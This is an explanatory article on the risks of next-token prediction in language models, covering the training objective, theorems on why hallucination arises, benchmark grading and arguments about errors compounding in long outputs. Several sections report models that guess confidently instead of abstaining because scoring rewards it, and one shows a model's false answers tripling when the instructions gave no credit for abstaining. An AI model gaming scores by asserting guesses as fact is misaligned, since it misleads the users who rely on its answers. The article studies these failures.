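# Safety risks of next-token prediction in generative language models

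## What next-token prediction is and when a risk belongs to it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants all begin this way, and developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

Assistants also state falsehoods fluently, go along with users who are mistaken, and sometimes reply badly to people in danger. One popular explanation attributes these failures to the first training task, next-token prediction, because continuing a text plausibly is different from telling the truth or looking after the reader. That could be right for only some of them. Telling which failures it explains requires a fairly exact idea of what the task rewards and how much of the finished assistant's behaviour it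 accounts for.

### What the training rewards

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's context is all the text it conditions on when it picks the next token. The chain rule of probability connects these single steps to whole texts:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of "Canberra is inland" is the probability that a text opens with "Canberra", times the probability of "is" after "Canberra", times the probability of "inland" after "Canberra is". *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that every distribution over sequences can be factored in this way. A large enough next-token predictor could therefore represent any kind of writing, including writing that took careful planning, but training may not find that predictor.

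Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, uses web pages, books, code and documents, often totaling between 5 and 50 trillion tokens according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Nobody has to label this text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program calculates a loss from the probability assigned to the correct one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model shown "I really like" when the next token is "chocolate". The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate", so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The average over all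 positions is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

Now suppose that the training text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. (Treat each city as one token.) The average loss depends on how the model divides its probability:

| Probability on Canberra | Probability on Sydney | Average loss in nats |
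|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |

If $q$ is the probability the model gives to Canberra, the loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A model that puts 99% on Canberra, the true answer, has more than twice the minimum loss and does worse than one that splits its probability evenly. Further training would push it back down towards 70%. If the proportions in the text were reversed, the best prediction would be 70% Sydney, because the objective rewards matching the text whether or not the text is right.

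Truth affects the loss because learning facts, logic and the rules of chess improves prediction wherever the text follows them. Most people who write down the answer to 347 × 28 write the correct one, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this example to argue that good prediction requires learning how multiplication works. A good predictor also learns how errors vary with context. For example, Sydney is presumably named as Australia's capital more often in careless travel chat than in atlases, where the error is almost absent. So a model can have learned the right answer and still produce the wrong one when the passage reads like the work of someone who would get it wrong.

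The formula also has no term for the consequences of an error. A wrong digit in a drug dose adds the same loss as a wrong digit in a football score, provided the model gave the two correct digits the same probability.

### From predicting to writing

To generate text, a program computes the probabilities for the next token, chooses one token, adds it to the context and repeats, a process called autoregressive generation. The same model with the same weights can have different error rates depending on how the program chooses. If the program samples, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model in the example will name Sydney 30% of the time. Developers can make the likeliest tokens even likelier by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so at $T = 0.5$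 Sydney's share drops to about 16%. A program that always takes the most probable token never writes Sydney, but it would always write Sydney if the model were trained on the reversed corpus.

The context also differs between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, a practice known as teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with use, where the model runs on its own output. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) warns that a model that has seen only real text may behave inconsistently when given its own tokens as input.

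"Next-token prediction" commonly refers to both training and generation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that much of the debate conflates them. The distinction matters in practice because if a model has learned to predict well but makes an error while generating text, a second program can check the draft, back up and try again. This doesn't work if training never produced a good predictor, because the model has no good predictions for the checker to recover.

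### From base model to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

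Some of this change needs no training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. The model was still purely predicting text. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into a dependable assistant, goes further in two different ways.

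Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. It keeps the cross-entropy loss, now computed over the answer's tokens, so the training text changes but the objective does not. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. Chen, in notes accompanying a Harvard course on AI safety, distinguishes the two methods by who writes the response. Developers supply it in fine-tuning, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce responses that scored well.

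For mathematics and code the score can come from a direct check, such as comparing the final answer or running the tests. For matters of taste and tact, developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers (originally from people, today often from other models) and train a reward model to predict which answer would win. The assistant then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

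where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The optimum multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the Canberra model, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, Canberra's probability rises from 70% to about 95%. If the people comparing answers share the popular mistake and reward Sydney instead, Sydney's probability rises from 30% to about 76%. In both cases, the new probability is the rate at which the model produces the word after the reward has shaped its behaviour, and no longer an estimate of how often people write it.

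Current assistants begin as next-token predictors and still emit one token at a time, but reinforcement learning has changed which tokens they emit, so they are no longer pure predictors. Developers put a lot of computing into this further training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

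The effect appears in models that predict text about equally well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In the figures from Kaplan's post that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the index scores come from differing test configurations, so small gaps deserve little weight. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

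Researchers disagree about how deep the reshaping goes. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Lambert leans the same way, comparing the base model to a ceiling that post-training tries to reach, but leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning only draws out abilities or also teaches new ones. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, report evidence against a strict version of the ceiling. They trained models to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (its parity), using text in which long worked solutions were rare. Models learned this efficiently when reinforcement learning followed prediction, but needed extreme amounts of data or computing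 with prediction alone.

Assessing risk may not require settling this. A model can gain an ability in pretraining and only later, through training with a reward model, develop the tendency to use it on a given user.

### Four places a risk can come from

A failure in an assistant can come from the training objective, meaning the cross-entropy loss and what it rewards. It can also come from the training data, which may contain errors, prejudice or instructions for doing harm, or from generating text one token at a time. Post-training can also cause failures, and so can deployment, which includes the assistant's instructions, tools and safeguards and how people use it.

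The test for telling these apart is to change one of the four, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the risk goes away.

Bachmann and Nagarajan give an unusually clear example of a failure caused by the next-token training objective. In their puzzle, several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Models with two different architectures failed after ordinary next-token training, even on new puzzles of exactly the kind they had trained on. When Bachmann and Nagarajan instead trained models to predict several tokens of the answer at once, without seeing the earlier answer tokens, the failure disappeared in some settings.

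Commercial systems seldom allow such a clean comparison, but their developers sometimes create a rough version by accident. According to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If o3 shows a fault that GPT-4o lacks, pretraining alone cannot explain it, and the likely cause is something that came after pretraining.

The test is awkward to apply because one error can have several causes. In the Canberra example, the model stops naming Sydney if the training text is corrected, if it always takes the most likely token, or if the loss is replaced with one that checks each answer against an atlas. It very nearly stops if post-training rewards the right answer. The data, the generation method, the loss and the post-training all count as causes, because the error depended on each of them. The remedies differ in how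 many errors they fix. Correcting the text about Australia does nothing for the capital of Turkey, whereas a loss that checked answers would work for any country in the atlas. A risk belongs to the objective in a strong sense only if it survives changes to the data, the generation method and the later training, and disappears when the objective is replaced. Many risks will belong to it in a weaker sense, because the objective passes on a fault that began elsewhere.

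The four sources are also not fully independent, since reinforcement learning can only work on responses that the model already sometimes produces. "Later training" can also be divided into several influences. For example, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures within reinforcement learning make a given trait more common.

Applying the test splits the popular explanation into three questions. One is whether a given risk is distinctive of next-token prediction. Possible examples include hallucination (a plausible false statement), the build-up of errors in long texts, and the personas, or characters, that a model simulates when it writes.

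Harm may also come from the absence of a person in the conversation, rather than from the model. When two people talk, each can notice trouble, act on it and answer for what was said. They also carry out conversational repair, the small checks and corrections by which speakers catch a misunderstanding. A user in distress who writes to a chatbot may have nobody to do these things, however the software works inside. It is an open question how much of the harm comes from that absence and how much from the training.

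Next-token prediction can be compared with several other designs. A predictor in the strict sense is trained only to give accurate probabilities. An agent is trained for reward, and its characteristic fault is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Diffusion language models refine many tokens together instead of writing from left to right, and world-model designs learn to predict how a situation will develop rather than how a text will continue. The oldest alternative is the scripted chatbot, which picks its replies from text that people wrote in advance, whereas a generative chatbot uses a language model to compose them. A scripted chatbot has no next-token objective, so any failure it shares with a generative chatbot needs a different explanation.

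## Why models trained on text state falsehoods with confidence

Hallucination has a more developed theory than most failures of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

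The model unsurprisingly lacked the date, but it gave one three times when it could have written "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace these answers to both stages of training. Pretraining leads a base model to produce such errors even if its training text is error-free, and developers grade later versions in a way that rewards guessing.

### Mistakes copied from people

An older explanation is that models repeat people's mistakes, as the model in the Canberra example repeats "Sydney". Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the benchmark TruthfulQA, which *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes as a test of whether models reproduce common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues list several post-training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, that have made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and popular errors.

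The model probably did not copy the wrong birthdays from its training text, because the web is unlikely to contain three different wrong dates for one computer scientist. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude copied mistakes by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many errors, so they expect real error rates to be higher than the ones they derive.

### Writing is harder than judging

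The argument starts with a set of plausible strings, meaning texts that read like something a person might write. The valid strings form the set $\mathcal{V}$, and the rest are errors, which form the set $\mathcal{E}$. "Einstein was born on 14 March" is in $\mathcal{V}$, and the same sentence with any other date is in $\mathcal{E}$. The training distribution $p$ assigns no probability to errors. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution $\hat{p}$ assigns to strings in $\mathcal{E}$.

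Now imagine an examiner who sets an "Is-It-Valid" test. The examiner draws half of the strings from the training distribution and half at random from the errors, and asks of each one whether it is valid. Nobody trained the model for this test, but anyone can use the model to take it: look up the probability $\hat{p}$ gives to the string, and answer "valid" if it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of error strings. That threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread everything it had evenly over the errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the test that the model gets wrong. Then

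$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the short proof in full. Suppose first that the model classifies an error as valid. The erroneous string makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The string therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when writing as to its error rate on the test.

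Suppose instead that the model rejects valid strings that make up 20% of the training text. These strings are 10% of the test, since half of the test consists of errors. If $\delta$ is near zero, the model also puts about 20% of its own probability on strings below the threshold. The valid strings among them can hold very little of this, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, for a total of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore be on errors, which the model will produce when it generates text.

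A question about a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, if we ignore "I don't know" as an answer, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1/364, or about 0.003. If the model gets 10% of the test wrong and $\delta$ is 0.01, its error rate when it writes answers is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 19%.

A model gets exactly 10% of the test wrong, compared with 50% for a coin flip, if it has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100, all mentioned equally often, and has no information about the other 20. For those 20 people, the best it can do is assign a probability of 1/365 to each day of the year. This is just below the threshold of 1/364 per person, so the model rejects the 20 true dates along with all the false ones. When it has to write a date for one of them, it picks a day at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its overall error rate is 19.9%, and the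 formula with $\delta = 0$ gives 19.7%, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

### Why pretraining keeps the gap small

The argument depends on $\delta$ being small. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker form of calibration, requiring only that the model and the training distribution put about the same total probability above one threshold.

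The cross-entropy loss pushes the model towards this. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss has size $\delta$, so if $\delta$ is not zero, some small change in $s$ will lower the loss. For instance, if the model puts 50% of its probability above the threshold and the training distribution puts 60% there, correcting the difference lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats. A network that can make such a simple adjustment will normally have made it by the end of training. For the same reason, 70% was the best probability for Canberra. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, agree with this. They show that the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the model after reinforcement learning is less so.

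Some models never make an error, but they predict text poorly. A model that recites random documents from its error-free training text is always right, and so is one that answers "I don't know" to everything. Among the 100 people above, a reciting model that has seen only 80 birthdays puts all of its probability on strings that make up 80% of the real distribution. Its $\delta$ is 0.2, and the bound falls below zero. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to the missing 20%.

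For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that anyone could combine a database of questions and answers, a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know" into a system that never hallucinates. The system would be a poorly calibrated model of text, but that would not matter to its users.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound depends on how well a model would do on the Is-It-Valid test, which is hard to know for a corpus the size of the web. For facts that follow no pattern, a theorem that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 offers a shortcut. The 2025 paper extends the theorem to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. The theorem uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed, which is to count the items that appear exactly once. If many birds in a survey are the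 only one of their species, the survey probably missed many more species.

We can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear only once. For example, if 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of the birthdays that could come up are missing from the text. The base model can only guess at those, so we should expect it to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

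The exact theorem subtracts correction terms. With 100 million training examples, these lower the minimum error rate from 20% to about 18%, less $\delta$. With one million, they lower it by more than 12 percentage points, so the rule is most useful for large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the share of facts seen once, so in this idealised setting the rule gives a fair estimate of the error rate as well as a minimum. They report that follow-up experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

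Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and capitals appear many times in the training text, whereas a private person's death date may appear in only a single obituary.

Invented citations, a notorious kind of hallucination, fit this explanation less well, because web pages, CVs and reference lists mention published articles, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, and suggest that the network may store titles less well than a database would. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably because its input is split into tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

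### How far the argument reaches

The derivation compares one distribution over whole texts with another, and it does not involve tokens or the order in which they are written. Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, and they regard writing one word at a time as statistically no more important than the fact that people speak that way. Their analysis leaves computation aside, so it does not cover the errors that a particular architecture can add or the mistakes that may build up as a text gets longer. The *Nature* abstract attributes the errors to "next-word prediction", which is how today's models do the fitting, but the theorem would apply equally to a model that produced a whole paragraph at once.

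The objective is a cause of these errors because it trains the model to match the text, and predicting the next token is only one way to do that. Later training can cancel the errors by moving the model away from the distribution it first learned.

Other theorists reach a related trade-off without using probabilities. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan imagined a generator that receives only valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its own attempts. As Das and Srivastava (2026) recount in *Innovation*, the generator can eventually reach a point where every string it produces is new and valid, even when nobody could identify the language from the same examples.

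A generator that avoids invalid output may have to give up breadth. Suppose the examples are 4, 8, 12 and 20. The language could be the multiples of four or all the even numbers. A generator that produces only multiples of four will be correct in both cases, but it will never produce 6, which is valid if the language is the even numbers. A generator that produces 6 will be wrong if the language is the multiples of four. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas formalised this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues summarise both lines of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Similarly, an assistant that discussed only famous people would make few mistakes about birthdays, but it would be of little use to people asking about anyone else.

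*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that no automatic detector can learn to spot hallucinations from correct examples alone, but that detection becomes possible when experts supply labelled mistakes. Pretraining text has no such labels, but post-training can provide them.

### Objections and a rival explanation

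One criticism of the theory concerns its assumptions. In the original framework of Kalai and Vempala, as Das and Srivastava describe it, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the text could produce, and every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. That assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to multiply can write a correct calculation that no one has written before. The theory therefore covers arbitrary details, as Kalai and Vempala present it, but it gives no reason to expect a fixed error rate on questions that a model can work out.

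Das and Srivastava also question whether calibration is the central issue. They define a model's innovation as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data, and prove that within this framework innovation and hallucination nearly always occur together. If few unseen statements are true and the model can't distinguish them from the false ones, most of the new statements it generates will be false. Giving up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops generating new statements. A larger corpus doesn't solve the problem either if the model keeps innovating. One of the 2024 bounds had left open the possibility that it would, because that bound became uninformative as the corpus grew.

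Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, attribute confident errors to limited memory rather than to the missing knowledge behind the birthday argument. In their model, such errors remain even though every true fact has appeared in training, everything else counts as false, and the system may abstain.

They treat factual knowledge as a list that the model must store in compressed form, and ask how much memory it needs to tell listed claims from unlisted ones. When true claims are rare, a system that accepts all of them and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false ones needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for a 1% rate of false acceptance and 10 bits for 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 3.3 bits per fact. At a 1% rate, a system that judged each possible birthday as a separate claim would accept between three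 and four wrong dates per person.

Guo and Li then consider a system that has too little memory to store every fact and whose true-or-false judgements are scored with a logarithmic loss. Its best strategy is to give high confidence to every true claim and the same high confidence to some false ones. Spreading doubt evenly or forgetting some facts would do worse. They saw this pattern in small networks trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. If they are right, teaching a model to say "I don't know" will reduce its false answers but also make it withhold some true ones. Letting it look facts up should help more, because the facts no longer have to fit in its weights.

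This explanation and that of Kalai and colleagues can both be true, and the invented citations seem to fit this one, since those facts were probably in the training text. Abbott makes a weaker objection in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, arguing that OpenAI confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. Pretraining doesn't label statements as valid or invalid, but the theorem doesn't assume that it does. Kalai and colleagues divide the strings into valid and invalid themselves, then calculate how much probability a model fitted to text alone must put on the invalid ones.

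### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could in principle stop the model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might earn a point but a blank is certain to score zero.

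Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both answer 60 questions correctly. On the other 40, their best guess is right one time in ten. One model declines to answer those 40, and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Grading rule | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing | 60 | 64 |
| Errors cost 1 point | 60 | 28 |
| Errors cost 3 points | 60 | −44 |

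Under the usual rule, the model that made 36 false statements scores higher. If an error loses $L$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. The right penalty depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, whereas a wrong load limit for a lift or false health advice could injure someone.

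On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. The newer GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini does better. With one point deducted for each error, it would score about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5.

The researchers then added a sentence to each question saying how they would score the answer, a format they call an open rubric. When the instructions gave no credit for abstaining, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time. It was right on 21.8% of the questions, slightly ahead of o4-mini, and wrong on 76.7%. The instructions had more than tripled its error rate, with the same weights and questions.

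*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names two contributors to false answers, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but doesn't separate them by experiment. The GPT-5-mini result helps separate them, because the model's knowledge was the same in both conditions. Most of the difference in false answers must therefore come from how readily it guessed.

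Benchmarks can influence which methods developers keep, even if, as OpenAI accepts, they do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four leading models they tried, but it also lowered their ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would drop the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved results at every penalty for errors, including zero.

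The incentive is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) reports an experiment with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The model became more accurate but entirely stopped abstaining, so it hallucinated at a high rate.

A model can learn to admit uncertainty if training rewards it for doing so. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test. In theory, a model could earn full reward under this scheme by never answering. According to the paper, this didn't happen because training also kept the model close to its starting point, and the smallest change that earned the reward was to keep the confident answers and drop the doubtful ones. *Rewarding Intellectual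 Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward must still be chosen carefully, since *KARL* finds that fixed scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can break down in training.

### Changes in grading and error rates in 2026

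The best-known benchmarks have changed little. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found no credit for abstaining in four other widely used benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

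Some laboratories and testers have begun to discourage wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numerical scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark in which work containing a material hallucination scores zero, however good the rest is. These are mostly new measures used alongside the old ones. Kalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, and want established tests such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench to state a penalty for errors in their instructions.

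Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals. When it launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, so their right answers barely outnumbered their wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

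Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate, and the lowest on the current list is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

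The earlier leaderboard also included Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67% of questions correctly and scored 43. This implies that about 24% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were missing or partial. If the two sets of questions are comparable, Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers and declined to answer about as often. Most of its improvement would then come from greater knowledge, and little from declining more often.

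## Do errors build up when text is written one token at a time?

Writing one token at a time may add errors beyond those that come from missing knowledge. The most-cited argument that it does comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun (2024), in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

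$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the chance of an error at each token, $e$, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 0.005%. Lowering $e$ only postpones the decline. Halving it doubles the length at which half of the answers are still correct, from about 700 tokens to about 1,400. LeCun calls autoregressive language models "doomed" and their problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still sees them as essentially a dead end, and that his new company has raised over $1 billion to build world models instead.

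### Errors that can be repaired

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that they cannot be undone. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the first assumption is strong, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The trade publication PPC Land reports that by September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors".

The second assumption, that a text can never recover from an error, matters more. If it holds, the chance that a text is correct is the product of the chances of avoiding an error at each token, given no earlier errors. That product shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer if the risk at each token stays above some fixed level, even if the errors are related.

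Now suppose that errors can be repaired. The text is either on track or in error. Each token has a 0.001 chance of taking it off track, and once it is in error, each token has a 0.1 chance of bringing it back. The share of the text in error settles at

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 1\%$$

If a model makes about one error per 1,000 tokens and each error lasts about ten tokens, the chance that the text is on track falls to about 99% within a few dozen tokens and stays there at any length. A text of 10,000 tokens would contain about ten errors but have a 99% chance of ending on track. The chance that it contains no errors is 0.005%. That lower figure matters if every token has to be right, but the 99% is more relevant for a long calculation that ends in one answer.

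Repair has to be very reliable, though. If one error in a hundred is permanent, the share of texts with no permanent error still falls exponentially, but more slowly, to about 90% after 10,000 tokens and 37% after 100,000.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether real systems behave that way. Miranda proposes measuring how often a language model succeeds at different lengths when it works with a verifier, such as the Lean proof checker, which tests every step of a proof. If a two-state model that allows recovery from errors fits the results better than $(1-e)^n$, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a verifier, and the case for abandoning language models weakens. The post reports no results from this test.

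Another reply, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), disputes the constant error rate. It argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as a text grows. However, if the share of difficult tokens stays fixed, at 9% for example, the chance that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially with length. With an error rate of 0.001 on those tokens and none on the rest, a text of 10,000 tokens would be correct 41% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens about 0.01% of the time. The argument holds only if the number of difficult tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis.

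In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives a theory in which the build-up of errors depends on the task. The theory gives an upper bound on accumulated error when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, which Majumdar takes to be typical of code, and a lower bound when distant tokens depend on each other, as in free-form writing. In this theory, periodic checks by a perfect verifier reduce the error.

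### Long tasks in 2026

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in METR's original test took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones to keep up with the models. If a day-long task takes 100,000 tokens, a model that could not repair its errors would have to make fewer than one error per 140,000 tokens or so to succeed half the time.

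Long proofs are a harder test, because Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, together with a version in Lean. Such successes count against LeCun's claim that the problem needs a major redesign, because the models still write one token at a time and the additions are ordinary software. They don't show that the models write without errors, since a checker can reject any number of failed attempts before one passes.

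Writing more can also make a model more accurate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any reasoning. The model could probably complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The comparison with day-long projects is rough because different tests use different tasks, but the gap is large. A formula in which every extra token adds risk cannot explain why the model needs those tokens to do harder work.

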